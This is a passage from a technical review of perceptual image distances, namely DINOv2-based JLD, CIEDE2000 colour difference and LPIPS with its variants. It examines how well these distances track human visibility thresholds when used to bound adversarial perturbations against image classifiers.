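Saini and colleagues also don't fit their metric, the Jacobian Lens Distance (JLD), to human judgements. It uses DINOv2-S, a network that learned to represent images without quality ratings. The network divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Its later layers combine these numbers into a summary of the whole image.

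JLD compares two images by their patch descriptions after the first of the network's 12 blocks. Many changes to these descriptions hardly affect the final summary, and Saini and colleagues discard them. They compute the Jacobian J of the summary with respect to each patch description and average JᵀJ over patches from 100 photographs to get one 384 × 384 matrix. They keep its 64 leading eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues make up 76.5% of the total, and call this set the lens.

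The distance has two parts, a lens term and an output term. The lens term is the root-mean-square difference between the two images' patch descriptions, measured only along those 64 directions. The output term is half of one minus the cosine similarity of the two summaries. For small perturbations, the output term grows with the square of the perturbation's strength, so the lens term dominates.

At least 89% of independent pixel directions leave the lens term unchanged to first order. A patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, and the lens produces 64 numbers for it. For an image with N patches, the local metric has 588N eigenvalues but a rank of at most 64N, so at least 524N of the eigenvalues, or 89%, are zero.

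The formula β/√λ then predicts an infinite threshold in all of those directions. The 89% depends on the network and the size of the lens, and doesn't measure how much people can see. A pattern chosen at random nearly always has some component in the other 11% of directions, so the figure doesn't mean that the lens misses 89% of perturbations. But if people can see even one pattern that lies entirely within the ignored directions, the lens distance at their threshold may be close to zero, and its condition number would be very large.

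Among the directions it registers, the lens resembles human vision in some ways. It is 2.3 times as sensitive in the smoothest quarter of a test photograph as in the most textured quarter. On another photograph, a brightness change needed an L2 norm about 4.5 times that of noise to reach the same JLD distance.

The lens fits contrast sensitivity less well. For light-dark patterns, it responds most at a lower spatial frequency than people do. It also responds too strongly to the finest colour patterns, so Saini and colleagues blur the colour in both images before comparing them.

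Saini and colleagues compared 16 distances on four databases, and JLD had the highest average correlation with ratings, 0.926 against 0.760 for PSNR. The researchers used no ratings to build the lens itself, but they did use ratings from two databases to choose among 245 versions of the method.

In the paper's own study, ten participants chose which of two distorted images was closer to the original in cases where image metrics disagreed. The majority agreed with JLD in 24 of 28 decided trials and with DISTS in 14 of 26. The study measured preference between distorted images, and the paper reports no visibility thresholds.

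Given the results for the CNN and On-Off, a high correlation with ratings is weak evidence about the most and least visible directions. Another test by Saini and colleagues addresses that question more directly. For eight photographs, they designed some perturbations to affect the lens as little as possible and others to affect it as much as possible, all with a nominal PSNR of 40 dB, or a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 steps. They compared both kinds with random noise at the same level.

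| Perturbation | Lens distance, relative to noise | LPIPS distance, relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to escape the lens | 1.23 | 14.5 |
| Designed to affect the lens | 134 | 1.23 |

The patterns designed to change the lens distance least changed it no less than noise did, but they raised LPIPS more than 14-fold. The patterns designed to change it most raised it 134-fold and barely changed LPIPS, which attackers also use to limit their perturbations. The two distances therefore rank the two kinds of pattern in opposite order, even though the patterns have nearly the same L2 length. Measuring human thresholds for these 16 perturbations, with the two-presentation task that Berardino and colleagues used, would show which distance is closer to human vision.

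## Colour differences and colour-based attacks

Colour scientists have long tried to build a distance that gives every just-noticeable colour difference the same value, and their work predates adversarial attacks on classifiers. Colour has only three coordinates, so they can measure the just-noticeable difference in many directions around many colours. The resulting formulas are good enough for an attacker to use, but they apply to uniform patches of colour and ignore spatial pattern.

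### MacAdam's ellipses

In 1942, David MacAdam published measurements of how precisely one observer could match colours. The observer looked at a fixed test colour and adjusted a mixture of lights until it looked the same. The mixture could vary only along a line of equally bright colours, and MacAdam repeated the task along lines in several directions. The observer made about 25,000 adjustments across 25 test colours.

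The matches scattered around each test colour, further in some directions than in others. MacAdam summarised the spread for each test colour as an ellipse in the xy chromaticity diagram, a standard map of colours that leaves out brightness. *Derivation of human chromatic discrimination ability from an information-theoretical notion of distance* (2016) describes each ellipse as the region in which two colours can't be told apart. But *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ellipse shows the standard deviation of the matches. It has the shape of a threshold contour only if thresholds are proportional to that standard deviation.

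In the standard tabulation of MacAdam's data, the long axis of an ellipse is between two and five times its short axis. The longest ellipse, in the green region, is about eleven times as long as the shortest, in the blue. So a fixed distance on the xy diagram may be far below the visible threshold in one place and far above it in another, and at every test colour its visibility also depends on direction.

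### CIELAB and its corrections

After MacAdam, colour scientists looked for coordinates that would turn his ellipses into equal circles. Others were spacing the paint samples of the Munsell colour system so that neighbouring samples looked equally different. Both efforts led to CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) adopted in 1976.

CIELAB starts from three numbers, X, Y and Z, which are weighted sums of the light in a colour. It divides each by its value for white and, except in very dark colours, takes the cube root. If f stands for the result, the coordinates are

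L* = 116·f(Y) − 16, a* = 500·[f(X) − f(Y)], b* = 200·[f(Y) − f(Z)].

CIELAB describes a colour with three coordinates. L* is lightness, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The colour difference ΔE76 is the straight-line distance between two colours' coordinates. CIELAB was meant to make equal distances look equally different everywhere, so its local metric is the identity matrix for every colour.

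If the true metric of perceived colour difference is curved, no choice of coordinates can make straight-line distances match it everywhere, just as no flat map of the globe can preserve every distance. CIELAB exaggerates differences between vivid colours in particular.

The current standard formula, CIEDE2000, keeps the CIELAB coordinates but varies the local metric from colour to colour. It splits a difference into lightness (ΔL′), chroma (ΔC′, a change in distance from grey) and hue (ΔH′), and divides each by its own weight:

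ΔE00² = (ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T·(ΔC′/S_C)·(ΔH′/S_H).

The chroma weight is S_C = 1 + 0.045C′, where C′ is the average chroma of the two colours. The hue weight is S_H = 1 + 0.015C′T, where T depends on the hue. At a chroma of 50 with T = 1, these weights are 3.25 and 1.75, so a contour of equal difference is 1.9 times as long in the direction of grey as across it. The lightness weight S_L is 1 at mid-grey and rises to about 1.75 at black and white. The last term tilts the contours for blues, where the long axes of the ellipses in the data don't point towards grey. A further correction stretches a* for colours close to grey.

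Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026) report in *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* that these corrections came from data on colour differences above threshold and greatly improved industrial tolerances. They describe the result as a locally adjusted formula rather than a consistent metric for the whole of colour space.

### Eight steps of green and eight steps of blue

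A vivid green has red, green and blue values of (15, 240, 15). Raising the green value by 8 steps gives (15, 248, 15), and raising the blue value by 8 steps gives (15, 240, 23). Both changes have an L2 length of 8, and they are equal in size under every other pixel norm too. Converting the colours by the usual rules for computer screens gives the following results.

| | L* | a* | b* | ΔE76 from original | ΔE00 from original |
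|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.15 | −81.59 | 78.23 | | |
| Green + 8 | 85.64 | −83.69 | 80.29 | 3.85 | 1.71 |
| Blue + 8 | 83.17 | −81.40 | 77.24 | 1.01 | 0.22 |

By CIEDE2000, the green change is nearly eight times as large as the blue one. Most of the green change is in lightness, which differs by 2.49 units, and the formula divides this by a weight of 1.51. The blue change barely affects lightness. It lowers the chroma by 0.82 and shifts the hue by 0.59, and the formula divides these by 6.07 and 3.28 because the colour is so vivid.

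*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that a CIEDE2000 difference below 1 is imperceptible and one between 1 and 2 is visible on close examination. By this rule, a viewer looking closely could see the green change but not the blue one. The blue value would have to rise by about 38 steps to produce the same colour difference as 8 steps of green.

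### Thresholds across colour space

MacAdam measured 25 colours, and values for other colours had to be interpolated. Hong and colleagues covered the part of a plane of equally bright colours that their screen could display. On each trial, a participant saw three blob-shaped objects for one second, two of the same colour and one slightly different, and picked the odd one out. A guess is right a third of the time. The threshold was the colour difference at which participants were right two thirds of the time.

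Measuring every pair of colours separately would take far too many trials, so Hong and colleagues assumed that a small change in the reference colour changes the thresholds around it only slightly. A computer program chose about 6,000 informative trials for each of the eight participants, and the researchers fitted a smoothly varying matrix of visual noise to the answers. The threshold is small in directions where the noise is small.

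The researchers tested the fit on another 6,000 trials per participant, covering 25 reference colours in one direction each. Predicted and measured thresholds had an average correlation of 0.84 and an average slope of 1.04, where a slope of 1 would mean no overall bias. This is a stronger test than most perceptual metrics get, because the fit did not use these trials.

Thresholds were lowest near the grey of the background and rose as the reference colour moved away from it. The ellipses' long axes tended to point towards grey, so people were worse at noticing changes in vividness than changes in hue. CIEDE2000's chroma and hue weights produce the same pattern. Hong and colleagues also drew contours at a fixed distance of 2.5 for each formula. The ΔE76 contours looked little like the measured thresholds, while those for CIEDE2000 and an intermediate formula, ΔE94, were much closer.

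Colour discrimination thresholds depend on what else is in view. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Chromatic Adaptation Systematically Reshapes Human Color Discrimination Thresholds*, say that adapting to a steady background profoundly affects them. A photograph has no single uniform background, so a colour formula may misjudge the same pair of colours in two different pictures.

Koenderink and colleagues measured colour differences in all three dimensions, using the red, green and blue coordinates that attackers use. Eight observers shifted the colour of a disc away from that of a surrounding ring in 14 directions, for each of 35 reference colours. The resulting ellipsoids varied in size across colour space much as CIEDE2000 predicts, but their shapes differed systematically from its predictions. The observers stopped when the disc looked notably different in quality from the ring, which took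 a change about ten times the usual threshold. The ellipsoids therefore describe moderate differences, and ellipsoids measured at threshold might have other shapes.

### A metric from a model of the visual cortex

CIEDE2000 is a set of corrections to older coordinates. In *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information*, Menke (2026) builds a local metric from a model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes.

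The model first computes the responses of the eye's three types of cone, which are most sensitive to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths, and divides each response by its value for white. It combines the results into two signals, one comparing L with M and the other comparing S with both, and compresses each so that it levels off for extreme colours. Three groups of model neurons then respond to these signals, one most strongly to changes in the first, another to changes in the second, and the last to a mixture of the two that varies with the colour.

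Each group contributes a term λ·nnᵀ to the Fisher information matrix, where n is the direction it prefers and λ is its sensitivity. A single term captures only changes along n, so the model needs at least two groups with different preferred directions to give a finite threshold in every direction. The groups also interact. For example, a strong L–M signal makes the model less sensitive to S, as recordings from monkeys suggest. Menke adds a separate term for brightness.

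Menke fitted the model's 17 parameters jointly to four datasets: MacAdam's ellipses, Koenderink and colleagues' ellipsoids, Wright's 1941 thresholds for lights of a single wavelength, and ellipses that Huang and colleagues measured with printed samples in 2012. The table gives each formula's error as a score called STRESS. A STRESS of 20 means that, after the best overall rescaling, the typical error is about 20% of the typical measured threshold.

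| Dataset | CIELAB | CIEDE2000 | CAM16-UCS | Menke's metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAdam | 41.9 | 37.6 | 30.5 | 23.9 |
| Koenderink and colleagues | 26.2 | 25.2 | 29.2 | 20.8 |
| Wright | 61.3 | 59.3 | 62.6 | 30.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | 35.8 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 30.8 |

(CAM16-UCS is a more recent colour space based on a model of colour appearance.)

Menke's metric has the lowest error on three of the four datasets, but it was the only one in the table with its parameters fitted to all four. Seventeen parameters are few for 96 measured conditions, so the model can't simply have memorised the data. Still, the table doesn't show how well it would predict new thresholds. Hong and colleagues' measurements would be a good independent test.

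The largest gain is on Wright's lights, which are purer than any colour a normal screen can show. On the colours that Koenderink and colleagues measured on a screen, Menke's metric improves on CIEDE2000 by only 4.4 points, and even plain CIELAB does almost as well as CIEDE2000. This is surprising given Hong and colleagues' result. Part of the reason may be that Koenderink's observers judged larger differences, or that the most vivid colours were left out.

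### Why small steps don't add up

Colour scientists usually calculate the distance between two widely separated colours by adding up small steps along the shortest path. So if B lies on that path from A to C, the distance from A to C equals the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

Roxana Bujack and colleagues reported in 2022 that adding up small colour differences overestimates how different two widely separated colours look, an effect called diminishing returns. Their experiment used shades of grey. Stark, Turton and Bujack (2025), in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, found the same effect along paths from green to pink and from blue to orange.

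Suppose colour B is 10 threshold steps from colour A, and colour C is 10 steps beyond B. A metric that is perfect at threshold puts C 20 steps from A, but a viewer might judge the difference between A and C to be only 1.6 times the difference between A and B. No adjustment to the local metric can fix this, because the distance is defined as the sum of the steps along the shortest path.

The damping may vary across colour space. If it were the same everywhere, the distance would still rank differences correctly, and an attacker could still use it to set a limit. Colour names may also matter. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, a study with seven observers, reports that the effect of colour categories grows with the size of the difference. *The origin of color categories* suggests that a colour space uniform for both small and large differences may be unachievable.

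Small differences matter most for an attack meant to be invisible, so diminishing returns are not a serious problem there. They are a bigger problem for attacks that make large changes and rely on the picture still looking natural.

### Attacks limited by colour distance

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, replace the pixel norm in an attack with a distance based on the CIEDE2000 colour difference, ΔE00. They compute ΔE00 between the original and altered colour at each pixel, then take the L2 norm of these values, which they call C2.

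One of their two attacks, PerC-C&W, modifies Carlini and Wagner's attack to minimise C2 instead of L2. The other, PerC-AL, alternates between two kinds of step. It changes the image to make the classifier err whenever the classifier is right, and to reduce C2 whenever the classifier is wrong. It keeps the successful image with the lowest C2.

The attacks altered 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels to make Inception v3 give each one a chosen wrong label. Every attack in the table succeeded on every photograph. The last column is the root-mean-square colour difference per pixel, calculated by dividing C2 by 299. L2 is for pixel values from 0 to 1, and L-infinity is evidently for values from 0 to 255.

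| Attack | Minimises | L2 | L-infinity | C2 | ΔE00 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | L-infinity | 2.51 | 1.59 | 318 | 1.06 |
| C&W | L2 | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114 | 0.38 |
| DDN | L2 | 0.82 | 7.62 | 112 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | C2 | 1.22 | 15.57 | 68 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | C2 | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57 | 0.19 |

Compared with DDN, the best of the L2 attacks, PerC-AL has a 38% larger L2 norm and more than twice the L-infinity norm, but about half the colour difference. Its average L-infinity norm is twice the usual budget of 8 steps, so a defender who considers only that budget would leave out most of these attacks. A different attack is smallest under each of the three distances.

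The advantage is clearer for stronger attacks. When Zhao, Liu and Larson required the classifier to be wrong by a wide margin, C2 rose to 238 for DDN and 115 for PerC-AL. The colour-based attacks were also somewhat better than the L2 attacks at surviving JPEG compression and fooling other classifiers, though success against other classifiers stayed below 8%.

### How they judged visibility

Zhao, Liu and Larson judged visibility without testing whether people could see the perturbations. They relied on example pictures, which they said looked more acceptable than those of the other attacks, and on lower C2 values. The second argument is circular, because their attacks minimise C2.

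Their simplest example uses a square of the same vivid green as above. They added random noise of up to 15 steps to the green channel in one copy and the identical noise to the blue channel in another. They report that the noise is visible only in the green channel, which fits the calculated colour differences. For photographs, they say the benefit is greatest in smooth areas of vivid colour and may be slight when the perturbations are already small. The last column of the table supports this caution, since the L2 attacks average less than 0.4 per pixel, well below the rule-of-thumb limit of 1. Many of them may therefore have been invisible even without the use of colour distance.

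C2 also seems to exaggerate the visibility of I-FGSM, which has by far the largest C2 even though its largest change to any value averages about 1.6 steps. In Redgrave and Czajka's study, people almost always missed attacks limited to one step. A faint change at every pixel adds up to a large C2, even if the eye blurs it away.

### What a per-pixel distance leaves out

Colour thresholds are measured on patches much larger than a pixel. Each blob in Hong and colleagues' study covered 2.5 degrees of the visual field and about 204,000 pixels. Applying such a threshold to one pixel at a time assumes that people see the colour of a single pixel as well as that of a large patch.

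Suppose an attacker raises the green value by 8 steps in half the pixels of a plain green 20-by-20-pixel square. The colour difference is 1.71 at each of the 200 changed pixels, so C2 is 1.71 × √200, or about 24. C2 is the same whether the brighter pixels fill the left half of the square, which creates an edge down the middle, or alternate like a chessboard, which may be too fine to see.

C2 also allows an attacker to concentrate the change in a few pixels. CIEDE2000 corrects for direction within each pixel's three colour values, but C2 combines the pixels by the same sum of squares as L2. For a 299-by-299-pixel photograph, PerC-AL's average C2 of 57 could come from a difference of 0.19 at every pixel, which nobody would notice, or from a difference of 57 at a single pixel, which would turn it into a completely different colour.

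Zhao, Liu and Larson partly address this by adding a measure of texture. They calculate the standard deviation of the pixel values in each 3-by-3 square, scale it to a number σ between 0 and 1, and multiply the colour difference by 1 − σ. Changes in textured areas then count for less, so the attack shifts the perturbation there from smooth areas, and masking helps to hide it. The weight depends only on the texture of the original image, so the measure still doesn't distinguish an edge from fine grain in the perturbation itself.

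Neither their attacks nor the ordinary ones work well in smooth areas of dull colour, such as an overcast sky. This may be because people can detect smaller colour changes near grey than elsewhere, as Hong and colleagues measured, and because a smooth area has no texture to mask them.

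## LPIPS as a limit on adversarial perturbations

A distance that adds up colour differences pixel by pixel gives an edge and fine grain the same value. LPIPS can give them different values because it compares neural network activations, each of which depends on a neighbourhood of pixels. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2021) proposed limiting attacks by LPIPS distance instead of a pixel norm.

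Classifiers trained on such attacks also resisted several other kinds of attack. LPIPS is a less reliable guide to what people can see. In the same paper's user study, people noticed one attack three times as often as another with the same LPIPS limit. Other researchers have made images that look very different from the original but are a small LPIPS distance from it.

### How LPIPS works

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS and tested whether networks trained for other tasks could predict which images look alike to people.

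To compare an image x with an original x₀, a program runs both through a network that classifies photographs, usually AlexNet or VGG. At each position in each layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one per channel. The program divides each list by its own length, which gives a list ŷ of length 1. It subtracts the two images' lists, multiplies each channel by a weight, and adds up the squares. It then averages over positions and sums over layers:

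d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ₀ₗ)‖².

Here Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l, the inner sum runs over its positions, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

The weights are fitted to human choices. Participants saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, small shifts, compression and the output of other networks. A small extra network predicts the choice from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. The classifier stays fixed, so the VGG version has only 1,472 weights to fit.

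Over six sets of patches, L2 agreed with people's choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%. Distances between AlexNet's activations agreed 68.9% of the time, even without fitted weights. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, but a distance can score higher. If four out of five people prefer the same patch, a distance that picks it scores 80%, while a randomly chosen person scores 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, on average.

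Most of these distortions were plainly visible, so we can learn little from the choices about the visibility threshold. Zhang and colleagues also showed people an original patch and a distorted one, for a second each, and asked whether they were the same. People said "same" for only 27.9% of the distorted patches. Distances that predicted the choices well also ranked these pairs well from most to least confusable. But a distance can rank pairs well on average even if its value at the visibility threshold varies with the direction of the distortion.

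### Why its sensitivity varies

LPIPS depends on the direction of a change in a layer's activations. Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations of 3 and 4 at some position. LPIPS divides this vector by its length, 5, which gives (0.6, 0.8). If a perturbation doubles both activations, the result is still (0.6, 0.8), so that position adds nothing to the distance. If a perturbation changes them to 4 and 3, the result is (0.8, 0.6), and the squared difference is 0.08 with both channel weights at 1.

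The LPIPS distance also depends on the original image. If the original activations are 30 and 40, the same change of +1 and −1 gives a squared difference of about 0.0008, a hundredth of the earlier value. A perturbation adds less to the distance where the original image already produces strong activations, which resembles visual masking.

For small perturbations, LPIPS is a squared distance under the local metric M = JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the weighted, divided activations. The square root of LPIPS is therefore the quantity to compare with L2.

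Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) measured how unequal the directions are in *E-LPIPS*. For images of 64 by 64 pixels, the largest eigenvalue of the local metric was on average about 112 million times the smallest. LPIPS can have the same value at people's detection threshold in every direction only if their L2 thresholds along the directions of those two eigenvalues differ by a factor of about 10,600, the square root of that ratio.

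That is hardly possible, because an image of this size has 12,288 colour values, so no change to it can have an L2 length above 255 × √12,288, or about 28,300 steps. If the least noticeable pattern is visible at all, the most noticeable one must be visible at a length of 2.7 steps, about the same as changing seven values by one step each. This calculation is rough because it applies a local formula to very large changes. Still, the largest threshold ratio that Berardino and colleagues reported for one observer was about 380.

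One likely cause is that LPIPS includes a classifier's late layers, whose sensitivities match people's less well than those of the early layers.

### A limit defined by what people cannot see

Laidlaw and colleagues define the changes they want to defend against using the true perceptual distance d*(x, x̃), which is how different an image x and an altered version x̃ appear to people. Their perceptual threat model contains every x̃ with d*(x, x̃) ≤ ε*, where ε* is the distance below which people cannot tell the two images apart and may differ from image to image. The model excludes visible attacks, such as a sticker on an object, even if people would still label the picture correctly.

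Nobody can compute d*, so they substitute LPIPS and call the result the neural perceptual threat model. They use the version of LPIPS without fitted weights and take its square root, so their distance is ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖, where φ(x) is the list of all the divided activations.

An attacker who works under this limit needs the small step δ that raises the classifier's error fastest. If g is the gradient of the error, the task is to maximise gᵀδ while keeping ‖Jδ‖ fixed. At the maximum, g is parallel to the gradient of δᵀJᵀJδ, which is 2JᵀJδ, so

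δ ∝ (JᵀJ)⁻¹g = M⁻¹g.

For the two-pixel viewer with M = diag(100, 1), and an error that depends equally on both pixels, the best step is proportional to (0.01, 1). This step changes almost only the second pixel, which the viewer sees poorly, whereas an L2 attack would change both pixels equally. The step hides the attack if M matches human vision, but if M is wrong, it favours the changes whose visibility M underestimates, so attacks limited by a metric are a severe test of that metric.

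The paper introduces two such attacks. Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) repeats the step above and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the limit. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) subtracts a penalty for exceeding the limit and makes the penalty ten times larger if the image still ends up over the limit.

### How visible the attacks were

Laidlaw and colleagues recruited participants for their user study through Amazon Mechanical Turk. On each trial, participants saw an original photograph and an altered version in random order, each for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen in between. They then said whether the two were the same or different. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the two photographs were identical, participants said "different" 4.1% of the time.

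Besides PPGD and LPA, the study covered five attacks with limits other than LPIPS. JPEG attacks alter the numbers that JPEG compression stores, StAdv shifts pixels slightly, and ReColorAdv changes colours across the whole picture. The table gives the share of altered photographs that people called different at three limits for each attack. The L-infinity and L2 limits are in steps out of 255, the PPGD and LPA limits are LPIPS distances, and the other limits are in each attack's own units.

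| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7% at 2 | 11% at 4 | 39% at 8 |
| L2 | 8% at 600 | 12% at 1,200 | 51% at 2,400 |
| JPEG | 6% at 0.0625 | 16% at 0.125 | 51% at 0.25 |
| StAdv | 8% at 0.025 | 17% at 0.05 | 37% at 0.1 |
| ReColorAdv | 14% at 0.03 | 42% at 0.06 | 75% at 0.12 |
| PPGD | 7% at 0.25 | 9% at 0.5 | 25% at 1 |
| LPA | 14% at 0.25 | 27% at 0.5 | 45% at 1 |

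The average LPIPS distance of an attack, measured with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed it. L2 and SSIM correlated less strongly, and even an untrained network did better than L2. This is good evidence that LPIPS is a better guide than L2 or SSIM to how noticeable different kinds of attack are.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, though, because it compares averages for whole attacks and doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts the visibility of changes to a single photograph. Each attack also appears at three strengths, so any distance that grows with strength will correlate somewhat with visibility for that reason alone.

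Comparing PPGD and LPA is a more direct test because both attacks use the same LPIPS limit. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD. This may be partly because PPGD doesn't always reach the limit. If both attacks did reach it, the LPIPS distance at which people start to notice a change clearly varies with the type of change.

Laidlaw and colleagues say that perturbations are similarly visible at limits with the same label, but at the medium limits people noticed them in 9% to 42% of pairs. They also describe LPA as imperceptible at a limit of 0.5, though people noticed it in 27% of pairs at that limit.

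The 39% for L-infinity at 8 steps is between the 27.4% for M-Attack-V2 and the more than 80% for the bird photographs. This test was probably harder than the arrow-key experiment because it used one-second views and a blank gap.

### Training against the LPIPS limit

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on attacks within an LPIPS limit. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet-100, which has 100 kinds of object. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each classifier still labelled correctly under attacks at the medium limits. "All five" counts a photograph only if all five non-LPIPS attacks failed on it.

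| Trained on | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attacks | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 attacks | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| LPIPS attacks (PAT) | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

PAT used none of the five attacks in training, yet its score against all of them was more than twice the next best. Most of the gain came from StAdv and ReColorAdv. L2 training did slightly better than PAT against L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks.

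On CIFAR-10, the best version of PAT labelled 27.8% of images correctly under every non-LPIPS attack. A model trained on the worst of those attacks for each image reached only 21.4%. However, PAT was less accurate on clean images, at 71.6% against 84.0%.

These gains require only that the five attacks have moderate LPIPS distances, so that one limit covers them all, even if LPIPS doesn't match human vision closely. The attacks' L2 and L-infinity distances vary far more, so a limit on either pixel norm would have to be huge to cover them all.

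The last column gives reason for caution about the LPIPS limit. Even the classifier trained on LPIPS attacks labelled only 2.4% of photographs correctly under LPA. Accuracy depends heavily on which network measures the distance. It was at least 39.6% when LPA used the classifier's own activations instead of AlexNet's, with the limit halved to allow for the different scale.

### Large changes at a small LPIPS distance

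In one of their attacks on LPIPS, Kettunen and colleagues added slight noise to a photograph and measured the LPIPS distance between the noisy and clean copies. They then altered the clean photograph to bring it as close as possible to an unrelated picture, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original within that limit. Across 30 photographs, using LPIPS with VGG, the altered images were about 16 times as far from the originals in L2 distance as the noisy copies were. The published examples look very different from the originals.

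In the opposite attack, Kettunen and colleagues maximised the LPIPS distance while keeping the L2 distance small. On average, the LPIPS distance between an altered photograph and its original was about three times that between two different photographs in the collection. They describe the altered and original photographs as near-identical to the eye, and use the small L2 distance as a stand-in for visual similarity.

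The first attack provides stronger evidence than the second. Its changes are large and obvious, so anyone who looks at the results can see that LPIPS is wrong. A small L2 distance doesn't establish that the second attack's changes are invisible, because that depends on visibility thresholds.

Their own metric, E-LPIPS, applies the same random changes to both images before comparing them, and averages the distance over many repetitions. The changes include shifts, flips, swapped colour channels, dimming and shrinking. A perturbation that exploits one exact arrangement of pixels then has less effect on the average. Against E-LPIPS, the first attack could move images only 3 times as far as the noisy copy. The eigenvalue ratio fell from 112 million to 25,600, so the range of thresholds shrank from 10,600-fold to 160-fold. Agreement with human choices stayed about the same, at 69.2%.

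### How researchers judged flips to be invisible

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested many metrics on the 64-by-64 patches from the LPIPS study. They kept 12,227 cases in which all the human raters had chosen the same distorted patch as closer to the original, then perturbed that patch until the metric ranked the other one closer.

The table covers cases where the metric initially agreed with people. PGD could change each value by at most about 4 steps out of 255, and the one-pixel attack could change a single pixel by any amount.

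| Metric | Agreed with people before the attack | Flipped by PGD | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

Ghildyal and Liu call the perturbations imperceptible, based on the root-mean-square change, the PSNR and their own inspection of the images. The first two measures contain the same information as L2, so they can't show that a particular pattern is invisible. For StAdv, they discarded every image with a root-mean-square change above 3 steps, removed more by eye, and cited an earlier user study by the attack's inventors.

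The one-pixel attack shows how weak the numerical evidence is. In one published example, the root-mean-square change is only 1.38 steps. If that average covers all 12,288 values, the L2 length is 1.38 × √12,288, or about 153 steps. All of that change is in one pixel, so each of its three colours could have changed by 88 steps. Ghildyal and Liu say the changed pixel is hardly visible, but many people might spot it if the 64×64-pixel patch were enlarged.

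Their main finding may hold despite this objection. A flip is an error whenever people would still choose the same patch, even if they can see the perturbation. Everyone originally preferred that patch, so a faint speckle would probably not change their minds. Repeating the choice test with the perturbed patches would have shown whether it did.

### Using a pixel norm as the judge

Researchers built LPIPS because pixel norms are poor measures of what people see. Yet to show that LPIPS exaggerates a change, they argue that people can't see the change because its pixel norm is small, which is circular.

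The argument does hold for changes whose norm is below the lowest visibility threshold in any direction. For the two-pixel viewer, every change with an L2 length under 0.1 is invisible, so a metric that gives one a large value is wrong. Above that length, a large value may be correct.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) perturbed photographs by up to 0.05 in L-infinity to maximize LPIPS. Nearly all the resulting LPIPS distances exceeded 0.5, which they treat as the point where people notice a change. They count this as a failure of LPIPS because they consider a change of 0.05 nearly imperceptible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, however, 0.05 is about 13 steps out of 255, well above the usual budget of 8 that many participants could already detect. The high LPIPS distances may therefore be correct for some of these photographs.

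Scoring metrics this way also favours pixel norms. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of length r can change an L2 distance by at most r, so L2 is stable by construction. In Ghildyal and Liu's PGD test, L2 was one of the two hardest metrics to flip, although it agreed with people least often before the attack.

### Metrics built to resist attack

R-LPIPS keeps the LPIPS formula but fits the weights on perturbed patches. Averaged over the paper's six sets of patches, it agrees with people 69.2% of the time, against 69.8% for LPIPS. When the experimenters attacked one of the two distorted patches at 8/255, the averages were 62.4% for R-LPIPS and 59.9% for LPIPS. This gain is small, and R-LPIPS under attack agrees with people slightly less often than plain L2 does without an attack.

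The attack also seems to have been weak. Ghildyal and Liu flipped 78% of LPIPS's correct choices with changes about half as large, on cases that should have been harder to flip because everyone had agreed on them.

Ghazanfari and colleagues then attacked Laidlaw and colleagues' classifiers, using R-LPIPS to limit the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the best PAT classifier's accuracy fell to 0.2%, from 9.8% under the original LPA. Both attacks had a limit of 0.5, but R-LPIPS is smaller for the same perturbation, so its limit may have allowed larger changes.

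Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their network f turns each image into a list of length 1, and its layers ensure that moving an image by a distance r moves the list by at most r. The distance between two images is 1 − f(x₁)·f(x₂). If a perturbation δ changes x₁, the distance changes by

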